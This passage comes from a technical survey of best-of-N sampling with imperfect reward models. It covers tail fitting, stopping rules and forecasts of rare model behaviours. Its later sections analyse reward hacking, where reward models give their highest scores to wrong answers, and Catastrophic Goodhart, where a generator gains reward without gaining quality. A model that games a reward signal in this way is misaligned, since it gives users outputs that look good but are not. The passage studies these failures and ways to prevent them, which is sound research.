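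On average, about 0.4% of a distribution lies above the best of 240 scores. A Gaussian fitted to the 240 scores gave a share of 1.8%, more than four times too high, so the upper tail in these data is typically thinner than that of a Gaussian fitted to the whole distribution. The most accurate formula for batches of up to 120, after correction for bias, fits an exponential distribution to e^r, where r is the rescaled score. This makes the tail of r fall even faster than a Gaussian's. At 240 scores, this tail was slightly too thin, with a share of about 0.3%. An exponential tail on the scores themselves was far heavier than anything Jacobson and colleagues observed.

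The stored scores use a low-precision number format, so the 960 scores for a prompt contain only about 60 to 380 distinct values on average, depending on the combination. Ties hardly affect best-of-N, but the top five scores used to fit a curve may include only two or three distinct values.

### Predicting the best of N from a small sample

If the upper tail of the scores is Gaussian, a modest sample is enough to predict the expected best score in a much larger one. Li, Qian and Mou assume that the top 20% of scores follow a Gaussian curve exactly, with unknown mean μ and standard deviation σ, and that the rest may have any shape. They fit the curve to only the top 10%, to leave a margin in case the estimated cutoff is too low.

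Truncated Gaussians have known formulas for their mean and variance. Let z be the point that a standard Gaussian exceeds with probability 10%, which is 1.28, and let λ = φ(z)/(1 − Φ(z)), with φ and Φ for the standard normal as before. Then the scores above the cutoff have

mean = μ + σλ

variance = σ² (1 + zλ − λ²)

For the top 10%, λ is 1.755 and the bracket is 0.169, whose square root is 0.411. Now suppose a researcher has scored 200 solutions to a maths problem, and the top 20 have a mean of 12.0 and a standard deviation of 0.82. Working backwards through the formulas gives

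σ̂ = 0.82 / 0.411 = 2.0

μ̂ = 12.0 − 1.755 × 2.0 = 8.5

The last step extrapolates with the rescaling rule for Gaussians, which gives an expected best of N of μ̂ + σ̂ E(N), where E(N) is again the standard Gaussian value. For N = 1,000 this is 8.5 + 2.0 × 3.24, about 15.0, and for N = 10,000 it is 16.2.

Li, Qian and Mou prove a bound on the error. Let m be the number of scores in the sample and α the share of the distribution that is Gaussian, here 20%. If m is large enough, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

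error ≤ c × [ √( log N · log(1/δ) / m ) + (1 − α/2)^N ]

The square-root term accounts for the errors in μ̂ and σ̂. Both errors shrink as 1/√m, so using four times as many scores halves this term. The error in σ̂ is multiplied by E(N), but E(N) grows so slowly that the term is only 1.4 times as large at N = 1,000,000 as at N = 1,000. The second term accounts for the irregular body of the distribution, which matters only if all N scores fall below the top 10%. At N = 100, the probability of that is about 0.003%.

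The theorem does not give numerical values for c, which depends on α, σ and the spread of the scores, so it can't be used to choose m. In samples the size of the example's, the standard deviation of the top 20 scores would typically be off by a little over 20%. If it had been 1.02 instead of 0.82, the predicted best score for N = 1,000 would have been 15.7, which takes about 3,500 samples according to the original fit. An ordinary sampling error can therefore make the estimate of the required N wrong by a factor of more than three.

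Their own experiments used even smaller samples. They tested the predictor by using it to choose which prefix to continue, with 20 to 65 scores per prefix, so each fit used only two to seven scores. Ranking prefixes is easier than predicting their best scores, because errors that affect all the predictions alike cancel out, so good rankings do not show that the predicted scores are accurate.

The bound also excludes the error that comes from assuming the wrong shape. Suppose the tail in the example were exponential, with the same mean and standard deviation in the top 10%:

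| N | Expected best, Gaussian tail | Expected best, exponential tail |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 15.0 | 15.4 |
| 10,000 | 16.2 | 17.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 18.2 | 21.1 |

Twenty scores could not reliably tell these two tails apart, and the gap between the predictions grows with N.

Li, Qian and Mou also suggest using the predictor to divide a sampling budget between prompts. Under their assumption, sampling one more output for a prompt that already has n raises the prompt's expected best score by σ̂ [E(n + 1) − E(n)]. The mean cancels, so if all prompts count equally, most of the budget goes to those with the widest tails, regardless of how good their typical answers are.

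### How tail-shape estimates go wrong

An obvious remedy is to estimate the shape of the tail from the data. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, looked at how reliable such estimates are. The standard method takes the scores above a high threshold and fits a generalised Pareto distribution to them. Among those scores, the chance of exceeding the threshold by more than y is then

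(1 + ξy/s)^(−1/ξ)

where s sets the scale and ξ is called the tail index. A positive ξ means a power-law tail (the 1/x³ law has ξ = 1/3), zero gives e^(−y/s), and a negative ξ means that the scores have a ceiling. A Gaussian has ξ = 0 in the limit of very high thresholds.

The standard error of the estimated tail index ξ is roughly (1 + ξ)/√n, where n is the number of scores above the threshold. To detect a difference of 0.10 in ξ between two generators with 80% probability, a researcher needs about 1,570 such scores from each. If the threshold marks the top 5%, that takes 31,400 outputs per generator. Li, Qian and Mou scored 5,000 continuations, which leaves 250 above that threshold and gives a standard error of about 0.06. That is small enough to distinguish a Gaussian tail from the 1/x³ law, but not from a tail with an index of 0.1.

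Zhou's experiment used toxicity scores rather than rewards. Four generators each wrote one completion for up to 30,000 prompts, and a classifier estimated the probability that each completion was toxic. The scores therefore come from many different prompts rather than from repeated sampling of one prompt. Zhou asked whether two generators could have about the same average score, and the same average in the worst tenth, but different tail indices. Three seemingly striking results about tail shape all turned out to be false.

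The first came from too few scores. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, only 100 scores exceeded the threshold, and adding noise to the input of one generator appeared to raise its tail index from 0.69 to 0.97. With 30,000 prompts, the difference shrank from 0.28 to 0.009. The pilot data had passed a goodness-of-fit test, so passing such a test does not guarantee a precise estimate of the index.

The scale of the scores also distorted the tail estimates. The classifier returns probabilities, which cannot exceed 1, yet the estimated indices were between 0.9 and 1.2, which would mean very heavy tails. For one generator, raising the threshold to the top 1% changed the index from 1.21 to −1.01, because many of its scores were clustered just below 1. Zhou then replaced each probability s with log(s/(1 − s)), which has no upper limit. The indices for the top 1% became roughly −0.18 to 0, indicating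 light tails on this scale, and the fits passed the test.

The third came from the choice of threshold. Zhou compared all six pairs of generators at five thresholds. At only one threshold, the top 3%, one pair appeared to differ by 0.139, with confidence intervals that did not overlap. The estimate for one of the two generators changed substantially at nearby thresholds, so the difference was noise.

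Zhou's protocol would have caught all three. Researchers set its limits before the main run, and any failed check ends the comparison:

| Check | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Similar averages | The 95% interval for the difference in means lies within ±0.10 |
| Similar tail size | The same for the average of the worst tenth, within ±0.20 |
| Enough data | At least 500 scores above the threshold for each generator |
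| Suitable curve | A goodness-of-fit test does not reject the generalised Pareto |
| Stable estimate | The index changes by less than 0.05 when the threshold moves by two percentage points |

A pair that passes must then differ in tail index by more than 0.10, with intervals that do not overlap. Only one pair was similar enough to compare, and its difference of 0.095 was too small. The protocol is cautious, since it would detect a true difference of exactly 0.10 less than half the time, and Zhou has not yet shown that it can detect a genuine difference in real data. Zhou also switched to the new scale and chose the top 1% after seeing the results.

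None of this rules out the predictor of Li, Qian and Mou, because they fix the shape ξ in advance and estimate only two other numbers. This makes the result less noisy, but it will be wrong if the shape is wrong. Jacobson and colleagues found that fixing the shape can be worthwhile in small samples. A generalised Pareto tail with an adjustable shape was less accurate than their fixed one at every batch size they tried. Still, Li, Qian and Mou report the fit above only one cutoff, the top 20%. Repeating it at the top 10%, 5% and 2% would be a simple way to check whether σ̂ is stable.

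### Deciding when to stop sampling

Anyone who has scored a batch of outputs can ask whether another batch is worth its cost. Jacobson and colleagues turn this into a rule. Let u be the win rate of the best output so far, its chance of beating a new one. A second batch of N outputs is then expected to improve on it by

N/(N + 1) − u + u^(N+1)/(N + 1)

The first term is the expected win rate of the best output in the second batch, and the last corrects for batches that fail to beat u. Sampling 40 more outputs raises the best win rate by 0.029 on average if u is 0.95, but by less than 0.002 if u is 0.99.

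The rule compares this gain with a penalty for each output and each second of waiting. Suppose the penalty is 0.0003 per output and 0.001 per second. With u at 0.95, a batch of 40 is worth drawing if it takes 5 seconds, for a total penalty of 0.017, but not if a busy server takes 20 seconds, which raises the total to 0.032. The time the first batch took predicts how long the second will take, so the user needs no information about the server.

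In practice, u is unknown. The best of 20 outputs has a win rate of about 0.95 on average, but in a particular batch it may be 0.85 or 0.99. Estimating u from the scores again requires estimating the tail of the distribution. Jacobson and colleagues use the exponential fit to e^r described above, then correct it with a regression trained on other prompts.

They simulated the rule on their stored scores and compared it with best-of-40. When time was not penalized, the rule reached the same average win rate with 10% fewer outputs. If u had been known exactly, the reduction would have been 25%, so imperfect knowledge of the tail lost more than half of the possible saving. A user who knows the distribution and draws outputs one at a time could use almost 49% fewer, but would wait far longer.

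When time was included, the saving at this standard ranged from 0% to 28% of the combined cost. It was largest when time was weighted heavily and a batch took time in proportion to its size. The delays were simulated, with the first batch's time perfectly predicting the second's, and Jacobson and colleagues have not tested the rule on a working server.

Win rates also don't show how much better a top output is. An increase in win rate from 0.99 to 0.999 is only 0.009, whether the reward score rises slightly or doubles. The rule would therefore stop sampling too early for someone hoping for an exceptional output from a heavy-tailed distribution.

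### Forecasting rare behaviours

Developers face a related problem when they test a model for unwanted behaviour. A test may use a thousand queries, while the released model receives millions. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict the worst cases in a large set of queries from a smaller set. Each query has its own probability p of producing the behaviour, and the worst cases are the queries with the highest p.

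They convert each p to a score ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p and has no upper limit. They then assume that, at the top, the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above ψ falls in a straight line:

log(share above ψ) = b − aψ

This is an exponential tail in ψ, so it belongs to the Gumbel class. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores by least squares. To find the value that one query in n exceeds, they set the share equal to 1/n, which gives ψ = (log n + b)/a. It follows that −log p falls as a power of n.

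Suppose one query in 100 has a p above 0.005% (−log p = 10) and one in 1,000 has a p above 0.09% (−log p = 7). Each tenfold increase in n multiplies −log p by 0.7, so the forecast is that one query in 10,000 has a p above 0.7% (−log p = 4.9) and one in 100,000 has a p above 3% (−log p = 3.4). A behaviour that a test of 1,000 queries would probably miss could become likely to appear among 100,000.

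Jones and colleagues checked the forecasts against real data by using tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. In their main experiments, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and the average error was 1.7 powers of ten. A Gaussian fitted to all the scores ψ had an average error of 2.4 powers of ten. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the tail fit.

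The difference was greater when they forecast the share of queries whose p would exceed a set threshold that at most a tiny fraction of the test queries had reached. The tail fit was off by an average of 0.8 orders of magnitude, and the Gaussian by 3.7. As with reward scores, a curve fitted to the whole distribution predicted its upper tail poorly.

A fit to ten scores uses far fewer than the 500 that Zhou requires. Jones and colleagues avoid estimating the tail index because fitting a straight line fixes it at zero. They justify the Gumbel class only by a loose analogy with how a model's error falls during training, so the evidence for the method is the accuracy of its forecasts. Much of the remaining error was noise from the small test sets. Averaging the forecasts of the share of risky queries over many test sets halved the error.

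The checks cover sets up to about a thousand times larger than the test, far short of the millions of queries a released model may receive. They also assume that later queries resemble the tested ones. That assumption would fail if users adapted their queries to the model, and a larger test of the same kind would not reveal the failure.

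## When wrong answers occupy the top of the score distribution

Best-of-N finds higher scores as N grows, but the answers improve only if the highest-scoring outputs are good. On problems with a definite answer, best-of-N succeeds when the highest-scoring correct output scores above every wrong one, so we can study it by modeling the scores of correct and wrong outputs as separate distributions.

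### The best correct score against the best wrong score

Among N outputs, about Np are correct and N(1 − p) are wrong, where p is the single-attempt success rate. Yano and colleagues show that for large N the random variation in these counts hardly matters, as long as small changes in the number of correct outputs do not change the accuracy sharply. If both groups have Gaussian scores, with means μc and μw and standard deviations σc and σw, the highest scores are roughly

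best correct ≈ μc + σc √(2 log Np)

best wrong ≈ μw + σw √(2 log N(1 − p))

The means stay fixed while the square roots grow without limit, so the highest score eventually comes from the group with the larger standard deviation, however much lower its mean is and however few of the outputs belong to it. The means determine which group this is only if the standard deviations are equal.

Suppose half of the solutions to a maths problem are correct. The correct ones have a mean score of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.7, and the wrong ones have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Of the solutions that score about 2, 79% are correct. The share falls to 68% at a score of 3 and 30% at a score of 4. A larger N moves the selected solution up this scale, first towards the level where correct solutions are most common and then past it. Numerical integration gives the accuracy of best-of-N:

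| N | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 65% |
| 10 | 77% |
| 100 | 73% |
| 1,000 | 60% |
| 10,000 | 40% |
| 100,000 | 21% |

The decline occurs even though both groups have light tails here and the reward model scores the correct solution higher in 79% of pairs containing one correct and one wrong solution.

The same reasoning applies to other distributions. For example, if the scores of correct and wrong answers have power-law tails with the same exponent, the share of correct answers among the highest scores settles at a constant, and further sampling no longer changes accuracy. If the tail for correct answers falls more slowly, accuracy approaches 100%, so a heavy tail in the overall scores does no harm when it consists of correct answers.

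### Four patterns of accuracy

Two separate conditions determine how accuracy changes with N. The first concerns the step from one sample to two. Let q be the probability that a random correct answer outscores a random wrong one. With two samples, best-of-N succeeds if both are correct, or if one is correct and it scores higher, so

accuracy at N = 2, minus accuracy at N = 1 = p² + 2p(1 − p)q − p = p(1 − p)(2q − 1)

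Accuracy rises at first if q is above one half and falls if q is below it. For Gaussian scores, the initial direction depends only on which group has the higher mean. The second condition concerns which group dominates the extreme upper tail, which for Gaussian scores depends on the standard deviations.

Yano and colleagues combine the two conditions into four patterns. They also measured the means and variances on real problems, which gives the share of cases that meet the conditions for each pattern:

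| Scores of correct answers | Predicted accuracy as N grows | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Higher mean, wider spread | Rises towards 100% | 18% |
| Higher mean, narrower spread | Rises, then falls towards 0% | 71% |
| Lower mean, wider spread | Falls, then rises towards 100% | 1% |
| Lower mean, narrower spread | Falls towards 0% | 10% |

Yano and colleagues call the second pattern reward hacking. The percentages measure how often the conditions hold, not how often accuracy fell, because the predicted decline may begin at an N too large for anyone to sample.

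### When the decline begins

A rough estimate of the turning point comes from setting the two highest scores equal and ignoring p:

μc + σc √(2 log N) = μw + σw √(2 log N)

√(2 log N) = (μc − μw) / (σw − σc)

N* = exp[ (μc − μw)² / (2(σw − σc)²) ]

In the example above, the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations by 0.3, so N* = exp(1/0.18), or about 259. This estimate is very sensitive to the difference in standard deviations. It would be about 23 if that difference were 0.4 and about 268,000 if it were 0.2.

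Yano and colleagues describe N* as the scale at which the highest score among wrong answers reaches the highest score among correct ones, which need not be the N with the highest accuracy. They report that N* agrees well with the best N on synthetic Gaussian scores. In the example, however, accuracy peaks at 77% between N = 10 and N = 20 and falls to 68% by N* = 259. A wrong answer has the top score more than half the time only beyond N = 3,000, partly because √(2 log N) overstates the highest score at these sample sizes. A user who stopped at N* would avoid most of the decline but would still draw more than ten times as many samples as the best choice of N.

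### Scores for 10,000 answers per problem

To test the theory on real scores, Yano and colleagues used responses recorded by Brown and colleagues, 10,000 for each of 2,878 problem-generator pairs. Six reward models scored the responses: four from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, one called RAMO, and one from the Allen Institute for AI (RB2 in the table). For each N, Yano and colleagues drew 1,000 random subsets of the responses and recorded how often the highest-scoring response in a subset was correct.

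They report the means and variances for three combinations of generator and benchmark. The table gives two of them, with the figure for correct answers before the one for wrong answers:

| Reward model | Llama 3 8B, GSM8K: mean | Variance | Pythia-12B, MATH: mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAMO | −2.8 / −4.0 | 0.49 / 1.4 | −5.4 / −7.3 | 3.7 / 6.9 |
| RB2 | 0.42 / −0.86 | 0.37 / 1.3 | −3.8 / −5.3 | 2.3 / 2.5 |
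| Skywork, Llama 8B | 11 / 5.7 | 22 / 28 | 0.29 / −6.1 | 42 / 48 |
| Skywork, Qwen 1.7B | 4.2 / 1.1 | 1.9 / 5.3 | −0.93 / −4.2 | 9.6 / 11 |
| Skywork, Qwen 4B | 11 / 7.8 | 1.9 / 6.3 | 5.3 / 1.2 | 17 / 15 |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 6.4 / 2.5 | 2.2 / 7.5 | −0.78 / −5.2 | 19 / 20 |

Correct answers had the higher mean score in all 18 combinations of reward model and dataset, and wrong answers had the larger variance in 16. Both exceptions involve the Skywork model based on Qwen 4B, on MATH. Taken at face value, the figures imply an N* of about 20 for RAMO on GSM8K and about 10^17 for the Skywork Llama model on the same benchmark. Values for individual problems can differ greatly from these benchmark-wide figures.

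A larger variance does not guarantee a higher upper tail, because it can also come from very low scores. On GSM8K, the wrong answers' scores were skewed towards the low end for every reward model, with a longer lower tail than upper tail. Part of their extra variance therefore came from low scores, which best-of-N does not select. In the Pythia-12B data on MATH, by contrast, the variances for correct and wrong answers were closer, but the ratio of upper to lower tail was larger for wrong answers under five of the six reward models.

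The Gaussian assumption is also doubtful for wrong answers. Yano and colleagues fitted several distributions to the scores of Pythia-12B's MATH answers and applied the Anderson–Darling test, which is sensitive to misfit in the tails. For the three Qwen-based Skywork models, a Gaussian passed on only 9% to 23% of the problems for wrong answers, compared with 41% or more for correct answers where the pass rates are clear. A skewed Gaussian passed on 41% to 55% for wrong answers. The reported likelihoods imply that a typical fit used only about 300 wrong answers, too few to show much about the top one in 10,000.

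With the Skywork Qwen 8B model, average accuracy rose from 33% at N = 32 to 39% at N = 8,192, even though most cases met the conditions for an eventual decline. Among the cases that declined, accuracy fell from 16% to 5% over the same range. A random subset of 8,192 of the 10,000 responses includes the highest-scoring one 82% of the time, so accuracy on each problem at N = 8,192 depends mostly on whether that one response is correct. The final drop on any one problem is therefore a noisy measure of the tail of its score distribution.

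### Slow progress even when correct answers win

The chance of failing a single problem falls roughly as e^(−Np) with an exact checker, but much more slowly with a reward model and Gaussian scores, even if the scores of correct answers have the wider spread.

Let k = σc/σw be greater than 1. The best correct score is roughly σc √(2 log N) above the mean. A single wrong answer exceeds that level with probability of about

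exp(−σc² log N / σw²) = N^(−k²)

The number of wrong answers is roughly proportional to N, so the chance that at least one outscores the best correct answer is about N × N^(−k²), or N^(−(k² − 1)). Sampling more outputs raises the best correct score, but it also produces more wrong answers that could exceed it.

Yano and colleagues use the Gumbel approximation in their main scaling formula, which has the exponent 2(k − 1). In their appendix, they do the calculation without that approximation and get k² − 1, along with factors that change more slowly than any power of N. With k = 1.5, the exponent is 1.25 instead of 1, so ten times as many samples eventually cut failures by a factor of about 18 instead of 10.

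If the spreads are equal, the exponent is zero and the failure rate falls more slowly than any power of N. Suppose half of the solutions are correct, the scores in both groups have a standard deviation of 1, and the correct solutions score 1 point higher on average. Best-of-N then fails 6.5% of the time at N = 100 and 1.6% at N = 10,000. An exact checker would fail only if every sample were wrong, which has a probability of about 10^−30 at N = 100. Nearly all of the failures with the reward model therefore come from selecting a wrong solution when the samples include a correct one.

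### Stopping before the decline

A user who has only a reward model does not know which answers are correct, so they can't observe the two score distributions directly. Yano and colleagues estimate them by fitting a mixture of two Gaussians to the scores so far. They treat the component with the higher mean as the correct answers and the other as the wrong ones. They stop sampling once they have at least 32 samples, the component with the lower mean has the wider spread, and the estimated N* is no larger than the number of samples already drawn.

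The table gives accuracy for four of the reward models, first over all cases and then over those where Yano and colleagues found reward hacking. The last column shows how much sampling and scoring the rule saved with a planned budget of 8,192:

| Reward model | All, N = 32 | All, N = 8,192 | All, with stopping | Hacking, N = 32 | Hacking, N = 8,192 | Hacking, with stopping | Saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
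| Skywork, Qwen 1.7B | 32.6% | 37.3% | 37.3% | 15.8% | 3.7% | 7.9% | 28% |
| Skywork, Qwen 4B | 33.1% | 37.5% | 37.6% | 25.2% | 17.9% | 20.0% | 21% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 33.5% | 39.5% | 39.4% | 15.7% | 4.9% | 8.6% | 28% |
| RB2 | 31.5% | 34.3% | 35.0% | 19.0% | 5.7% | 11.6% | 32% |

The rule mostly saves computation. Overall accuracy hardly changed, except for a gain of 0.7 percentage points with RB2. At intermediate budgets, the rule often lowered accuracy by a few tenths of a point. In the hacking cases, it prevented only part of the decline. Stopping all of those cases at 32 samples would have given much higher accuracy, but the user cannot identify them in advance.

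Yano and colleagues also compared their rule with five versions of a stopping rule by Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi, giving each method the same average budget. At 1,024 samples per problem, their rule reached 33.9% and the best alternative 32.2%. At 32 samples it was slightly worse, with 31.6% against 31.8%.

The mixture fit can go wrong when wrong answers have the higher mean, which happened in 11% of cases. Usually the rule does nothing in these cases, because the lower component has the narrower spread. It does harm in the 1.4% of cases where accuracy would first fall and later recover, since it may stop before the recovery. Requiring the two means to differ by at least one point cuts those cases to 0.4% and still lets the rule act in 57% of all cases, down from 71%. But a mixture fit always returns two components, even when every answer to a problem is wrong, and the scores don't show whether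 the upper component contains correct answers.

### Over-optimisation and heavy-tailed errors

The rise and fall of true quality was familiar before anyone compared these tails. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller reward models on its preferences. They then selected outputs with a smaller model and measured their quality with the large one. For best-of-N, quality relative to a single sample followed

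quality = d(α − βd), where d = √( log N − (N − 1)/N )

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. Quality peaks at d = α/(2β) and then falls. Since d increases only from 1.2 at N = 10 to 2.4 at N = 1,000, a user may need to vary N over many orders of magnitude to see the whole curve. The formula describes average output quality on a continuous scale and does not show which outputs cause the decline.

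*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the reward as true quality plus an error, and examines what happens when developers train a generator to score highly while limiting how far it moves from the original. Developers usually limit this with a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average logarithm of how much more likely the new generator is than the original to produce the new generator's outputs. The paper proves that if the errors are heavy-tailed, some generators achieve arbitrarily high reward with a tiny KL divergence and no more true quality than the original.

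The power law from earlier, in which the chance of exceeding x is 1/x³, shows why. One output in 10^18 scores above a million. If the new generator produces such outputs once in every 1,000 attempts and otherwise behaves like the old one, its average reward rises by at least about 1,000. The KL divergence is only about 0.001 × log(10^−3/10^−18), or 0.03, because the new generator rarely produces these outputs and the logarithm grows slowly. If the high scores are due to errors, quality does not improve. With an exponential tail, outputs that score above a million have probability e^(−1,000,000), and the same change requires a KL divergence of about 1,000.

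Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, weakening the KL penalty lets the best generator reach arbitrarily high true quality. They adapted a discrete optimisation method to examine the tails of actual reward models, and the results were consistent with light-tailed errors. Other researchers also found light tails when they sampled many outputs per prompt.

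However, light tails alone do not prevent reward hacking in best-of-N. In the maths example, accuracy falls towards zero although every distribution is Gaussian. Wrong answers receive more variable scores than correct ones, so the errors depend on quality and the favourable theorem does not apply. The variances that Yano and colleagues measured suggest that such dependence is common, so finding light-tailed errors does not rule out this cause of reward hacking.

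### Is best-of-N the wrong procedure?

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, ask how well any selection method can do with an imperfect reward model. They measure the model's error ε as the root mean square difference between its scores and the true reward, over the generator's own outputs. They also define coverage, a number C that is large when the generator rarely produces the outputs that an ideal generator would. For any method, they prove, there is a case where expected quality falls short of that ideal by at least

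¼ √(C ε²)

If the ideal generator produces only the top 1% of the original generator's outputs, C is 100. With ε = 0.02, a shortfall of 0.05 is unavoidable in the worst case. The top 1% carries only a hundredth of the weight in the average squared error, so errors there can be as large as 10ε without pushing that average above ε². A reward model that is accurate on typical outputs can therefore be unreliable on the ones best-of-N selects.

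Best-of-N reaches the best possible guarantee only under a strict coverage condition and with a well-chosen N, and its quality declines beyond a certain N. Huang and colleagues propose an alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, which picks its final output at random, with a probability that rises roughly in proportion to the score. They prove that it reaches the optimal guarantee and that its quality does not decline as N grows. In their GSM8K experiment with the OASST reward model, accuracy rose and then fell with best-of-N, but rose and levelled off with InferenceTimePessimism.

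Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, dispute the practical conclusion of the earlier paper, which Block also worked on. They point out that developers usually train reward models on comparisons, so the numerical size of the errors has little meaning. Doubling every score changes ε but not which output best-of-N selects. They instead measure how often the reward model and the true reward rank two typical outputs differently, and judge the selected output by its win rate. Under these measures, they prove that best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal, and that InferenceTimePessimism can be arbitrarily worse than a variant they propose.

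They also note that in Huang and colleagues' experiments, tuned best-of-N mostly outperformed the more complicated method. Both papers agree that tuned best-of-N is optimal for answers that are simply right or wrong, and that best-of-N suffers from reward hacking when N is too large.

A small N limits the damage. Suppose one output in 10,000 contains a flaw that the reward model greatly overrates. At N = 100, the chance of drawing such an output is 1%, so best-of-N returns one at most 1% of the time. At N = 10,000, the chance of drawing one is 63%. Sriraman and Block's variant applies the same idea by limiting how much more likely an output is to be selected than to be drawn in a single sample. Its quality provably does not fall as N grows, but the user must choose the strength of the limit instead of N.

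### Adapting caution to the estimated tail

Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, adjust the degree of caution for each prompt. They rescale rewards to lie between 0 and 1 and look at how outputs cluster near the maximum, using the model

chance that a score is within u of the maximum = u^(1/κ)

The share of outputs within 0.1 of the maximum score is one in ten billion when κ = 0.1 and 32% when κ = 2. Hsu and colleagues call the distribution with κ = 2 heavy-tailed, but they mean only that many outputs score near the maximum, since a bounded score cannot have a heavy tail in the earlier sense.

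Their analysis weighs the reward gained by selecting high-scoring outputs against the risk from errors in their scores. Strong selection is worthwhile when high scores are rare. Selection should be milder when many outputs score near the maximum, because there is less to gain and errors matter more.

The procedure estimates κ from the gaps between the maximum and the highest √N scores. It then computes α = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀), where κ₀ is typically the median of κ over other prompts, and chooses an output at random with a weight of

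[1 + (α − 1)r/λ]^(1/(α − 1))

where r is the score and λ controls the overall strength. As α approaches 1, the weight becomes e^(r/λ), which strongly favours the top scores. At α = 2 it rises only linearly. With λ = 0.1, for example, an output that scores 0.9 is about 55 times as likely to win as one that scores 0.5 under the exponential weight, 2.5 times as likely at α = 1.5, and 1.7 times at α = 2.

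Hsu and colleagues tested Best-of-Tails on GSM8K, MATH and multiple-choice questions in mathematics and chemistry, with three generators, four reward models and up to 1,024 samples. Best-of-N's accuracy typically rose and then fell, while the linear method stopped improving early. Best-of-Tails generally reached a higher peak than the linear method without the later decline. It behaved similarly on AlpacaFarm, a collection of open-ended instructions, where a second reward model's scores stood in for true quality.

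The estimate of κ can be unreliable. At N = 1,024 it uses only 32 scores, and Hsu and colleagues warn that it is noisy below 50 samples. They also warn that it can be inaccurate when the distribution has several peaks, as often happens when correct and wrong answers are mixed. A more basic problem is that κ describes all the outputs together. If two prompts have the same overall tail, the method would select equally strongly on both, even if the tail contains correct answers on one and wrong answers on the other.

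### Sampling in proportion to reward

*Sample, Don't Search* introduces QAlign, a method that gives up on finding the highest score. Its target is a fixed distribution in which an output's probability is

(probability under the generator) × e^(r/β), rescaled to sum to 1

High-scoring outputs become more common, but an output that the generator almost never produces needs a very high score to appear often. The constant β sets how strongly the reward affects the target distribution. More computation brings the samples closer to that distribution without changing it.

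QAlign samples from the target distribution with a Markov chain, a sequence in which each output depends on the one before. At every step it picks a random position in the current output, keeps the text before it, and has the generator write a new ending. If the new output has the same length, QAlign accepts it when its score is at least as high, and otherwise accepts it with probability e^(−drop/β), where drop is the decrease in score. With β = 0.5, an output that scores one point lower replaces the current one 14% of the time. A correction factor accounts for differences in length. QAlign chooses the final answer by majority vote over all the visited outputs, so a single overrated output has little influence.

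QAlign is a form of search as defined here, despite the paper's title, because the scores of earlier outputs affect which prefixes it continues. Each step rewrites half of an output on average, so QAlign generates about half as many tokens as independent sampling would for the same number of outputs. However, its steps cannot run in parallel.

The same paper explains that increasing N in best-of-N resembles lowering β in the weight e^(r/β) and trusting the reward model more, whereas QAlign keeps β the same however long it runs. If scores are Gaussian with standard deviation σ, weighting by e^(r/β) raises their mean by σ²/β, and best-of-N raises the typical selected score by about σ √(2 log N). The two increases are equal when β ≈ σ/√(2 log N), which falls as N grows.

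This comparison assumes that one Gaussian component dominates the upper tail, and the evidence for that is limited. The paper's simulation of the Gumbel law did not use actual rewards. The paper separately plots 1,024 actual reward scores for each of nine GSM8K prompts and fits a mixture of two Gaussians to each set. The scores may form two clusters because the reward model was trained on comparisons to separate preferred answers from rejected ones.

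The main test used Tülu 3 8B, an openly available generator, with the reward model from the same project. Each method had 1,024 samples per problem. In the weighted vote, each independent sample counts in proportion to e^(r/β):

| Benchmark | Best-of-N | Majority vote | Weighted vote | QAlign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 31.6% | 49.4% | 53.0% | 58.0% |
| GSM8K | 74.3% | 86.3% | 85.2% | 87.8% |
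| TruthfulQA | 45.3% | 43.7% | 46.1% | 51.5% |
| MMLU-Redux | 57.1% | 59.4% | 62.2% | 62.5% |
| IFEval | 59.3% | 72.6% | 49.5% | 75.4% |

MATH500 is a subset of MATH, TruthfulQA has questions that invite common misconceptions, MMLU-Redux covers academic knowledge, and IFEval tests whether outputs follow detailed instructions. Because IFEval has no single final answer to vote on, its vote selects the output that overlaps most with the others.

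The first two columns show that reward models can give their highest scores to infrequent wrong answers. On MATH500, the most common answer was correct on 49.4% of the problems, but the highest-scoring answer was correct on only 31.6%. So on at least 17.8% of the problems, the most common answer was correct but the reward model gave its highest score to a rarer, wrong one. On GSM8K, this happened on at least 12% of the problems. A rare type of error adds little to a reward model's average error, but a large sample is likely to contain it.

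Much of QAlign's lead over best-of-N comes from voting. Comparing QAlign with the weighted vote isolates the effect of search, because both methods target the same distribution and choose the final answer in the same way, but the weighted vote uses independent samples. QAlign beat the weighted vote by 5 percentage points on MATH500, 2.6 on GSM8K and only 0.3 on MMLU-Redux. If the generator rarely produces high-scoring outputs, a few samples dominate the weighted vote, whereas QAlign can build on a good prefix once it has found one.

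With a reward model trained specifically for GSM8K, best-of-N was more accurate than QAlign at some intermediate budgets before its accuracy declined. On GSM-Symbolic, which changes the numbers and wording of GSM8K problems, QAlign only matched a majority vote that ignored the reward model. A majority vote over answers from a generator trained on the preference data averaged 65.6% on the five benchmarks, compared with 67.1% for QAlign, but was slightly better on three of them.

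## Why reaching a rare output in stages can be cheaper

QAlign beat the weighted vote because it could build on a good prefix instead of starting again from the prompt. Multilevel splitting, a method for simulating rare events in physics and engineering, uses the same idea. It sets intermediate levels on the way to the event and continues only from the simulations that reach each level.

### A small probability as a product of larger ones

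Suppose an output has to score above a high threshold L₆, and choose lower levels L₁ to L₅ on the way. By the definition of conditional probability,

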